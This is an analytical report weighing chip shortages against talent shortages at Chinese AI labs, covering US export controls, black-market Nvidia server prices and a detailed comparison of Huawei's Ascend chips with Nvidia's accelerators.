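# Whether chips or talent limit Chinese AI developers, and what the gap in domestic chips implies

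## What it means for an AI lab to be short of chips or short of talent

Several Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, develop large AI models that are nearly as good as the best American ones. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that the leading Chinese models trail "by several months or more". People who follow the industry give two main explanations for this lag. One is a shortage of chips, because since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the processors used to train and run such models. The other is a shortage of talent, meaning researchers and engineers who can find new methods and make very large training runs work.

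If a shortage of chips holds Chinese labs back, their lag depends on export rules and on how fast China's own chip industry grows. If a shortage of talent does, extra chips would change little, and where researchers train and choose to work matters more.

### What a lab does with its chips

A lab (a company or division that develops large models) needs chips for four kinds of work. Pre-training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up, on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) until the model predicts the next token well. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers. Research experiments are smaller runs that staff carry out before any large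 run to decide which ideas to try at full scale.

All this work runs on accelerators, or AI chips, which multiply large tables of numbers in thousands of parallel units. The units sit idle unless numbers reach them fast enough, so the chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor. In pre-training, a chip does a lot of arithmetic with each parameter it loads, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In inference, it has to read the parameters again for every new token and does little arithmetic with each, so memory speed often matters more. Large runs also spread one model over thousands of chips, and then the links between chips can limit the speed.

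A rule of thumb for estimating the size of a training run is that pre-training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use. A model that uses 30 billion parameters per token and is trained on 15 trillion tokens needs 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H800, made for the Chinese market, peaks at 989 trillion operations per second, but real workloads achieve only a share of that peak, known as utilization. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pre-training and less for reinforcement learning. At 25 percent, the example takes about three million chip-hours, or nine weeks on 2,000 chips, and costs some $6 million at $2 per chip-hour.

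Labs spend far more than that on compute (computing power), because the final run is the smaller part of the work. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that the runs behind its released models took only 9.6 percent of it. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax, a Chinese company with a budget of about $140 million, and 12.3 percent at Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, with $216 million. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. So a lab with too few chips can often still do the training run that produces its next model, but it loses most of the trial and error beforehand. A follower can skip some of that by learning from the leaders, which would explain MiniMax's higher share, but Zhipu's share is much closer to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern.

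To add up different chips, analysts convert them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 (H100e). Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Because the unit measures only arithmetic, it can overstate or understate a chip's usefulness. It overstates the H800, which counts as a full H100 even though Nvidia slowed the links between chips to satisfy US rules. It understates the H20, a later Nvidia chip for China, for developers that mainly want to serve customers. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, but according to the Congressional Research Service's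 *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia optimized it for inference and memory bandwidth.

### The marginal test

A lab's binding constraint is the input that would improve its models most if the lab had a little more of it. Chips are a lab's constraint, rather than talent, if ten percent more chips would improve its next models more than ten percent more skilled staff would. Wanting more chips isn't evidence of this, because every lab wants more. Even OpenAI, an American company free to buy whatever Nvidia sells, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

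The answer depends on how well one input can stand in for the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort $F$ as a standard function of research compute $K$ and skilled labour $L$:

$$F(K,L)=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight of compute and $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily a lab can replace one input with the other. It follows that the gain from one percent more compute, divided by the gain from one percent more labour, is

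$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

When $\sigma$ is below 1, the exponent is negative, and the fewer chips a lab has per researcher, the more it gains from extra chips relative to extra staff. Its researchers have more ideas than they can test. When $\sigma$ is above 1, good researchers make up for running fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better, so a lab with few chips per researcher can do well by hiring.

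Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from the wages, headcounts and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and the result depended on how they measured compute. When they used raw operations, $\sigma$ was 2.58, which means that labs can easily substitute staff and compute for each other. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of a leading model each lab could run, $\sigma$ was −0.10, statistically no different from zero, which means that extra staff achieve nothing without extra experiments. The second measure seems closer to how labs describe their work, since some ideas fail only at scale. But that estimate rests on 27 observations and assumes that research compute was always one third of training compute. Whitfill and Wu concede that it could be badly wrong if that ratio changed over time, so the formal evidence leaves open whether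 extra staff can make up for a shortage of chips.

A lab can also be short of compute for one purpose but not another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, inference and training as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside labour and data. A Chinese lab could have enough chips for its final training run but too few for experiments.

Money is the third candidate. A lab may be unable to afford chips that it is allowed to buy, and Chan's testimony blames both export controls and limited capital for the position of Chinese startups. Alibaba, one of the richest Chinese developers, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Epoch AI has also collected the accounts of two Chinese startups, from their stock-market filings, and set them beside press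 reports on Anthropic:

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Jan–Sept 2025 | Zhipu, Jan–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Compute for R&D | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (includes other costs) | 48 | 72 |

MiniMax spent about three times as much on R&D compute as on staff, and Zhipu two and a half times. If both companies divided their budgets sensibly and could buy what they liked, ten percent more compute would help them two and a half to three times as much as ten percent more staff. It would also cost that much more, so any test of which input limits them has to account for price. A company free to buy both shifts its spending until another dollar of chips would help as much as another dollar of salary, and after that it is limited by money. In the sense that matters for export controls, a lab is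 short of chips when a dollar of chips at the American price would help it more than a dollar of salary and nobody will sell it chips at that price.

### What each shortage would look like

If a lab is limited by chips, it would likely ration its services when demand jumps, train smaller models than its staff could handle, pay well above the American price for restricted chips, and slow down when it loses a source of chips.

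Some of this has happened. In January 2026, after a new model brought a rush of users, Zhipu announced that it would cap daily new subscriptions to its coding service at 20 percent of the usual number, according to Bloomberg's *China AI firm Zhipu limits coding agent access as demand soars*. Three weeks later it raised the price for new subscribers by at least 30 percent, according to Li and Cash (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises*. This is modest evidence on its own, because Zhipu called the squeeze temporary and any company can misjudge demand for a popular product.

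Black-market prices are stronger evidence of a chip shortage. A server with Nvidia's B300 chips, which the US bars from sale to China, cost about 4 million yuan there in late 2025. By April 2026 it cost 7 million yuan, or about $1 million, compared with roughly $550,000 in the United States (The Next Web, 2026, citing Reuters). *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the price at $2.8 million in early November, and *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported offers of up to $3.4 million later that month, five to six times the American price. The market is thin and illegal, and the highest figure is an asking price, but buyers who lacked only money would not drive the price to several times its level elsewhere.

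The American rules are only part of the cause. The Reuters report, also carried by The Standard, attributed the spring price rise to a crackdown on smuggling and strong demand. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that by the summer Beijing was adding to the shortage through a customs freeze on chips that Washington had approved, and that even servers with the five-year-old A100 had tripled in price.

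If talent is the limit, extra chips should sit idle or run at low utilization, and labs with as much compute as their rivals should still fall behind. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) comes closest to testing the second prediction. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and relates their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models, to their training compute, release period and developer. Among the best models of their time, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. Other things equal, ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50 percent to about 69 percent.

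Which developer built a model explained 14 to 18 percent of the variation across all models. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer, and Microsoft got 60.5 times as much. Mertens and colleagues found that this kind of advantage mostly helps developers build small, efficient models and does little to push the frontier, although one as large as Microsoft's could in principle offset a tenfold shortage of chips.

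This evidence favours chips over talent, with some reservations. The developer effect includes data and the use of stronger models as teachers, so it is a poor measure of staff quality. The regression includes only the compute for the training run, leaving out the experiments that account for most of the spending on Denain and Wu's figures. Compute also grew about 5,000-fold between the best model of the first period and the best of the last. Using that much hardware takes very good engineers, so part of the effect attributed to scale is due to talent.

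If a lab is limited by money, it is likely to pass up chips it could legally buy, grow soon after it raises capital, and trail richer Chinese rivals that face the same export rules.

### US chip controls, 2022 to 2026

Testing whether labs slow down when they lose access to chips requires knowing when they lost it. The Congressional Research Service documents most of the changes to US export controls up to September 2025. Since 2023, the controls have measured chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

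- 7 October 2022: The first controls, the subject of CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, stop Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. Nvidia responds with the A800 and H800.
- 17 October 2023: A second package, more ambitious than the first in the view of the research firm Rhodium Group, extends the controls to the A800 and H800. Nvidia responds with the H20.
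- 2 December 2024: The US restricts high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* sets out.
- 15 January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips.
- April 2025: The Commerce Department requires a licence for the H20 (the Congressional Research Service's own table has May).
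- 13 May 2025: The Trump administration announces the end of the Diffusion Rule and warns that using Huawei's Ascend chips violates US controls.
- July and August 2025: The US clears the H20 for sale again, in return for 15 percent of the proceeds.
- 15 January 2026: The US moves chips of the H200 class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.
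- 31 May 2026: Official guidance confirms that foreign units of Chinese-headquartered companies need licences too, a requirement that the law firm Greenberg Traurig traces to November 2023.
- 19 November 2026: A rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese companies.

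A US export control may not affect a Chinese lab until a year or more after Washington issues it, and may hardly affect a lab that can rent the same chips abroad. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China for months after the first controls, and DeepSeek used it for its language model. Chinese companies have also had time to stockpile chips before new rules took effect.

### What lab leaders say

The people who run Chinese labs know what their labs lack, but their word is weak evidence on its own because they are asking investors for money and governments for permission to buy chips. Blaming a chip shortage helps them with both, since it excuses a lag without faulting their staff and is a problem that investors and governments can help fix. The same caution applies to the remarks of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

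Zhipu co-hosted a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, within days of its stock-market debut. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translated much of the discussion. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as China, and that serving customers already used the vast majority of his team's compute. He put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in three to five years at 20 percent, and called that very optimistic. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, thought the gap with the United States might still be widening. The moderator ended the panel by calling for more capital and compute.

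Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reported the event as a joint warning from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu figures, and relayed one analyst's suggestion that they were lobbying Beijing to allow purchases of the H200. The timing makes that plausible, since Beijing was reportedly about to decide and Washington formalized its side of the arrangement three days after the summit. The suggestion is still a guess about motives, and the warning could be true even if they were lobbying.

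Remarks that don't help the speaker's case for chips deserve more weight. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, fits badly into a joint warning: he called the chance of a Chinese leader "quite high". He did name chipmaking as a bottleneck, but thought it more important that China has too few people willing to take very risky bets on unproven ideas. That is a talent constraint of a particular kind, a lack of appetite for risk among people whose skill he praised, and no shipment of H200s would cure it. (A researcher freshly hired from OpenAI does have some interest in the view that such people are rare.)

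Lin's complaint about serving customers can be compared with financial accounts, and it does not hold for every Chinese lab. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu spent $9 million on inference and $183 million on compute for R&D. But by late January 2026, it was turning away new subscribers. This is better evidence of a shortage than anything said on the panel, because turning them away lost Zhipu revenue just after it had gone public.

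## Huawei's Ascend 950 against Nvidia's chips

Huawei has a larger share of China's accelerator market than any other Chinese designer. A lab that can't get Nvidia's chips will probably use Huawei's, so the difference between the two companies' chips is a fair measure of what the lab loses.

Huawei's best chip of 2025 was the Ascend 910C. Its successor, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions that share the same dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) but have different memory. Xu (2025) said in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech at Huawei's annual conference, that the 950PR is for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. The 950DT is for training and for decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer token by token. Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic but little memory bandwidth, so the 950PR uses cheaper, slower memory.

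The table compares these chips with four of Nvidia's: the H100, the H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory), the B300 (the top chip of the Blackwell generation) and Blackwell's successor, Rubin. Speeds are in PFLOPS, or quadrillions of operations per second.

| Chip | First shipments | 8-bit speed (PFLOPS) | 4-bit speed (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
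| Ascend 910C | early 2025 | none (0.75 at 16 bits) | none | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | due late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 |
| H100 | 2022 | 2 | none | 80 | 3.3 |
| H200 | 2024 | 2 | none | 141 | 4.8 |
| B300 | 2025 | about 5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 |
| Rubin | second half of 2026 | about 17 | 35 | 288 | 22 |

The Huawei rows come from Xu's speech and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. The Nvidia rows come mostly from Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of the two companies and from the specifications that Blablová and Rahman (2025) collected in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. All the speeds are theoretical peaks.

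A chip can store a number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but each time the length halves, a chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second and has half as much data to move from memory. DeepSeek trains its models in 8 bits, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the newsletter Tech Buzz China. The 910C has no native 8-bit floating-point format, so DeepSeek converted its models to 8-bit integers to run them on that chip.

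### Why the 950 scores below the 910C

Total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules, largely removes the choice of format, because it multiplies speed by bit length. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so the three scores are:

$$\text{Ascend 910C: } 752 \times 16 = 12{,}032$$

$$\text{Ascend 950: } 1{,}000 \times 8 = 8{,}000$$

$$\text{H200: } 989 \times 16 = 15{,}824$$

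The 950's 4-bit speed gives the same TPP of 8,000, because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, and halving the length only doubles the chip's speed. The 950's TPP is a third lower than that of the chip it replaces and half that of the H200.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in late 2025, McGuire saw this drop as a possible sign of trouble at SMIC, mainland China's leading foundry (contract chipmaker). He also suggested that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips, might have illicitly made most or all of Huawei's earlier ones. The die sizes fit that account. By Epoch AI's figures, the 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly from TSMC. The 950 has two of about 400 square millimetres each and depends much more on SMIC. It has 40 percent less silicon than the 910C but only 33 percent less TPP, so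 its TPP per square millimetre is slightly higher.

Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the sake of yield, the share of dies that work. Defects land at random on a wafer, the disc of silicon that a foundry cuts into dies, and a larger die is more likely to catch one. With $D$ fatal defects per square millimetre and a die of area $A$, the yield is roughly

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70 percent, which implies a $D$ of about 0.0026. At that defect density, 18 percent of dies measuring 665 square millimetres would work, against 35 percent of dies measuring 400. A wafer of the smaller dies would produce 3.3 times as many working dies, each with two thirds of the TPP, so it would provide about 2.2 times as much computing power. SMIC's real defect rate may be quite different, and chipmakers can often switch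 off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest, but a company short of good wafers still has a sound reason to sell a weaker chip.

TPP also doesn't measure most of what Huawei improved. The 950DT has 25 percent more memory bandwidth than the 910C, and its links to other chips carry 2.5 times as much data. Huawei also used some of the smaller die to support the way Nvidia's chips execute programs, which should make it easier to move software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's.

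### Between twofold and tenfold

At 4-bit precision, the B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950. At 8-bit precision, the 950 is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping four years earlier. The 950DT has slightly more memory bandwidth than the H100 and half as much as the B300.

Price changes the comparison again. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, Nvidia offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but both companies offer the same bandwidth per dollar, 0.2 gigabytes per second. However, the 950DT has no authoritative price, and the near parity in bandwidth may already be out of date. In September 2026, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, said that Huawei had recently raised the chip's price by 60 percent because components were scarce. If the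 chip cost $20,000 before the increase, it now costs $32,000, and Nvidia offers 1.6 times the bandwidth and 5.4 times the arithmetic per dollar.

Few Chinese labs, however, can buy Nvidia's chips at the American price. In November, a B300 server, which normally holds eight chips, cost $2.8 million on the black market, or $350,000 per chip. Even at $32,000, an Ascend provides more arithmetic and bandwidth per dollar than a B300 at that price.

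For a real workload, the ratio depends on how many operations the chip performs with each byte it loads from memory. If $I$ is that number, $P$ the chip's peak speed and $B$ its memory bandwidth, then

$$\text{speed} \le \min(P,\; B \times I)$$

At 4 bits, the 950DT needs to perform 500 operations per byte read from memory to reach its peak speed, and the B300 needs about 1,700. Below 500, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the B300 is only twice as fast. At 1,000 operations per byte, the 950DT runs at its full 2 PFLOPS while memory bandwidth limits the B300 to 8 PFLOPS, so the B300 is four times as fast. It reaches its full advantage of 6.75 times the 950DT's speed only above about 1,700. Decode usually falls towards the low end of this range, and prefill and pre-training towards the high end.

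Cunningham modelled whole systems of Ascend chips and GB300s (B300s paired with Nvidia's own general-purpose processors) and found a similar spread:

| Measure | Nvidia's lead per chip |
|---|---|
| Memory size and bandwidth | about 2 times |
| Inference | 3 to 5 times |
| Training of leading models | 8 to 10 times |

In inference, the GB300's modelled lead over the 950DT is only 2.9 to 3.3 times, and the two chips use about the same energy per generated token. Huawei's chip is therefore a reasonable substitute for serving customers if a lab can get three or four of them for each GB300 it would otherwise use. DeepSeek's founder has used a similar ratio, four to one.

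The gap is larger in training for two reasons. Training depends more on arithmetic, where Nvidia leads about fivefold when both chips use the same format. Losses across the cluster account for the remaining factor of 1.6 to 2. Thousands of chips train one model together and constantly exchange updates, so they all wait for the slowest. In inference, separate copies of a model serve different users, so a slow chip delays only its own copy. If a machine fails during training, the run may have to restart from its last saved state. A lab that uses Huawei's chips also needs several times as many for the same run, with more links and more parts that can fail.

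For one large Chinese training run, Cunningham assumed 30 percent utilization, a figure Huawei reported for a run on about 6,000 chips, and that the cluster made progress for 40 to 75 percent of the elapsed time. Under these assumptions, the chips delivered between 12 and 23 percent of their peak. Because this range is so wide, the eight-to-ten ratio is a rough estimate.

Fewer measurements exist on actual hardware. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C, an older Huawei chip, performed about 60 percent as well as an H100, although its 16-bit speed on paper is 76 percent of the H100's. It therefore fell further short of its peak speed than the H100 did, probably in part because Huawei's software is less mature. Consistent with this gap, The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and its peers still train largely on Nvidia chips and then run the finished models more on domestic ones.

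### Has the gap really widened?

In an article published by Epoch AI in July 2025, Blablová and Rahman wrote that Chinese chips were catching up, with Western chips going from about ten times as fast in 2018 to only three times as fast by 2025. A year later, Epoch AI put Nvidia's lead over Huawei at about seven times and forecast that it would reach 17.5 times in 2027. On the face of it, after years of narrowing, the gap had begun to widen within a year.

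Part of the explanation is the starting date. Blablová and Rahman also list 16-bit speeds for individual chips, in trillions of operations per second, and these show Huawei losing ground for much longer:

| Year | Nvidia | Huawei | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | V100: 125 | 910A: 256 | 0.5 times |
| 2020 | A100: 312 | 910A: 256 | 1.2 times |
| 2022 | H100: 989 | 910B: 376 | 2.6 times |
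| 2025 | B200: 2,250 | 910C: 752 | 3.0 times |
| 2026 | B300: 2,500 | 950: about 500 | 5.0 times |

The last Huawei figure assumes that the 950 is half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, which agrees with the ratios Cunningham gives.

In 2019, Huawei's Ascend 910A was twice as fast on paper as Nvidia's best chip. TSMC manufactured the 910A until 2020, when the US government cut Huawei off from TSMC, and Nvidia has pulled further ahead with each generation since. In 2022, the Chinese start-up Biren announced a chip that slightly beat Nvidia's H100 on paper, but it also relied on TSMC and was never made in large numbers. So the gap narrowed early in the period between 2018 and 2025, and it did so because Chinese designers could have their chips made in Taiwan.

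The number format explains another part. The move from threefold to 6.75-fold is an increase of 2.26 times, which breaks down as

$$2.26 \approx 1.11 \times 1.50 \times 1.35$$

The first factor is Nvidia's step from the B200 to the B300, and the second is Huawei's step down from the 910C to the 950. The third appears only because Epoch AI switched from 16 bits to 4. The B300 is 5.4 times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, while the 950 is about 4 times as fast. In a constant format, the gap still grew from three to five times, and fivefold is the better number for a lab that trains in 8 bits.

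The switch can also make Huawei look better. The 910C has no 4-bit mode, so its fastest mode is 8-bit integer arithmetic, presumably at about 1,500 trillion operations per second. The B300's 4-bit speed is nine times that, and by this comparison the 950 has narrowed the gap.

The forecast of a 17.5-fold gap comes from dividing Rubin's 35 PFLOPS at 4 bits by the 950's 2 PFLOPS. McGuire used TPP and the two companies' 2025 roadmaps to forecast a similar gap, 17-fold by late 2027. Both roadmaps have since changed in Huawei's favour. Huawei originally planned to release its next chip, the Ascend 960, in the last quarter of 2027. On 17 September 2026, it announced that one version, the 960DT, would arrive in the first quarter of 2027 and another, the 960PR, in the third quarter, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI cites reports that systems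 with Rubin's successor, Rubin Ultra, have been delayed to 2028.

The 960 should double the 950's speed, to 2 PFLOPS at 8 bits and 4 at 4 bits. Huawei doesn't appear to have cut that target to launch earlier. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports up to 8,000 PFLOPS at 8 bits for a system of 4,096 chips, or 1.95 each. If the 960DT arrives on time, Rubin will be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's best chip only for the few months between Rubin's first shipments and the 960's, and 8.75 times as fast for most of 2027. For 2028, Epoch AI expects Rubin Ultra to be 9 to 18 times as fast as the 960. The 960 also passes the H200 on TPP, at 16,000 against 15,824, which McGuire had expected only in late 2027.

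The gap looks steadier when measured in years. The 960DT would match the H100's arithmetic speed a little over four years after the H100 shipped. The Ascend 970, planned for late 2028, should come close to the B200 of late 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

Blablová and Rahman found that bandwidth grew by 24 percent a year on Chinese chips and 13 percent elsewhere, and thought the next generation might bring parity. Nvidia's lead did shrink, since the B200 had 2.5 times the bandwidth of the 910C and the B300 has twice that of the 950DT. But Rubin has nearly three times the bandwidth of the B300. That is 5.5 times as much as the 950DT has, and about 2.75 times as much as the 960 will have if Huawei doubles bandwidth as planned.

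Huawei also faces domestic competition from Alibaba, which presented the Zhenwu V900 on 22 September 2026. Alibaba called it the most powerful AI chip in China and said it had three times the performance of its predecessor, the M890. ChinaTechNews's *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China's most powerful AI chip* (2026) lists 216 gigabytes of memory, 50% more than the 950DT, and native support for 8-bit and 4-bit formats. The links between chips carry 1.2 terabytes per second, compared with the 2 terabytes per second that Huawei advertises for the 950. Alibaba had not published a figure for arithmetic speed (Downing, 2026, *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator*), so its claim that the V900 is China's most powerful AI chip cannot be checked. Mass production is due in the first quarter of 2027, the same quarter as the 960DT.

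### Where the difference comes from

Transistor density accounts for a factor of about two. SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin fits 224 million. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light, out of China, so SMIC has to expose the same layer several times with older machines. This is slower and costlier, and creates more chances for error. Epoch AI expects both foundries to improve and TSMC's twofold advantage to last through 2030.

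Area accounts for about another factor of two. Rubin has two dies, each close to the largest size that a lithography machine can print, about 850 square millimetres, and the 950's dies are less than half as big. Density and area together would make Rubin roughly four times as fast as the 950, but it is 17.5 times as fast at 4 bits. The remaining factor of four or so comes from the design of the arithmetic units, clock speed, electrical power and other things. The lack of advanced lithography explains the lower density directly and the smaller dies indirectly, through yield. It doesn't obviously explain all of the rest, some of which could come from Nvidia's better designs. This estimate is crude, because faster transistors also allow higher clock speeds.

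Huawei's roadmap nevertheless doubles speed with each generation, so the 970 would be four times as fast as the 950. SMIC's next process will increase density by only about 20 percent, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger dies bring back the yield problem. If a package holds more dies, one bad joint can ruin a greater number of expensive parts. Nvidia is also enlarging its packages. The area available in TSMC's packages should grow from 5.5 times that of the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

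### Joining thousands of weaker chips

Huawei can't match Nvidia chip for chip, so it connects more chips into each system. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks and peaks at about 300 PFLOPS at 16 bits. Nvidia's NVL72, a single rack of 72 chips, reaches 180 PFLOPS with B300s. Huawei gets about 1.7 times as much computing power from 5.3 times as many chips.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is supposed to connect up to 8,192 of the 950DT chips in 160 cabinets covering 1,000 square metres. In his speech, Xu compared it with Nvidia's planned Rubin system, then called the NVL144, and said that Huawei's would have 56.8 times as many processors and 6.7 times the computing power. At the time, Nvidia was counting the two dies in each Rubin package separately. It has since renamed the system NVL72. If each package counts as one chip, Huawei's system uses 114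 times as many chips for 6.7 times the computing power, so each Rubin is about seventeen times as powerful as a 950DT. Huawei's own figures therefore support its critics' forecasts, at least until the 960 arrives.

Adding up peak speeds also assumes the network can keep all those chips busy. The network inside an NVL72 is non-blocking, meaning that every chip can send data to any other at full speed (0.9 terabytes per second with Blackwell chips) even when all 72 are sending at once. The CloudMatrix 384 is non-blocking too, at 0.4 terabytes per second, but Huawei can't extend that to 8,192 chips. Instead, it connects 64 chips within a rack, 16 racks into a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods through a further layer of switches.

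Neighbouring chips in this hierarchy have short, fast connections, while data for a distant chip crosses several shared links that may be congested. Huawei's figure for the SuperPoD, about 1 terabyte per second per chip in each direction, is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. Data may reach a distant chip more slowly. Huawei doesn't publish how much data can pass between the two halves of the system at once, which is needed to estimate the slowdown.

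Nvidia's network also has a weak point. Its speed drops ninefold, to 0.1 terabytes per second per chip, when data leaves the rack, so programs have to keep their heaviest traffic within the rack's 72 chips. Programmers using Huawei's system have more chips to work with but have to consider where in the system each part of a job runs.

Huawei's design suits some workloads, such as mixture-of-experts models. These models consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. When a model is spread over a large system, each chip holds fewer experts and has more memory free. The messages between chips are also tiny, so the bandwidth of the links matters less than how quickly they can send and receive each message. Epoch AI thinks good engineering could use these properties to narrow the practical gap with Nvidia, but finds too little evidence from production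 use to conclude that it closes the gap.

The systems Huawei has shown in 2026 are smaller than those Xu described. *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* (Jin, 2026), on the Russian site iXBT, reported that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD presented in July had 1,024 chips, which is one pod in Huawei's hierarchy. Huawei planned a 960 system of up to 15,488 chips, but the Atlas 960E it launched in September holds up to 4,096 (Huawei, 2026). Larger versions may still follow, but Huawei may have found the biggest designs hard to build, as even Nvidia did with its first 72-chip Blackwell racks, or hard to sell.

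One clear advantage of the 960E over the plan for the 950 is that it reaches the same 8,000 PFLOPS at 8 bits with half as many chips, and so has far fewer connections that can fail. Huawei also moved the parts that convert electrical signals into light closer to the processors. It says 5,500 of these units replace 48,000 separate optical modules and save more than 550 kilowatts.

### Stacked logic from 2030

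For the longer term, Huawei is betting on a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks two or more layers of logic. This fits more transistors into each square millimetre of chip area without SMIC having to make them smaller. Signals can also travel a short distance vertically instead of a long way across the die, which saves time and power. Hybrid bonding joins the layers by fusing copper pads on one die directly to pads on the other. Chinese companies are strong in packaging, and US controls don't cover much of the equipment for bonding two layers, so Huawei can pursue this without the lithography machines it lacks.

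Huawei is starting with phone chips. It reports that its first folded chip, in 2026, has 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre than the previous one. It also reports 41 percent lower power and a 13 percent higher clock speed, but it measured these at different voltages, and the chip can't deliver both at once. Huawei plans to bring folding to its accelerators with the Ascend 990 in 2030. By 2031, it aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process, a generation beyond the one TSMC plans to introduce by 2028.

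A large accelerator will be much harder to fold than a phone chip. A stack works only if both its dies do. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1 percent of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would. These figures exclude any losses from bonding the dies together. An accelerator also gives off hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps ten for a phone chip, and the heat from one layer has to escape past the other.

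Nvidia will probably ship chips with stacked dies before Huawei does. It expects to ship its Feynman generation in 2028, reportedly with stacked dies made on TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process. If both layers use that process, Feynman would have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 137 million for the unstacked Ascend chips Huawei could make then.

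## How many AI chips China can make

For now, China can't make enough AI chips, mainly because it makes very little of the memory they need. If it could, the chips' weaker performance would be less of a problem for Chinese labs.

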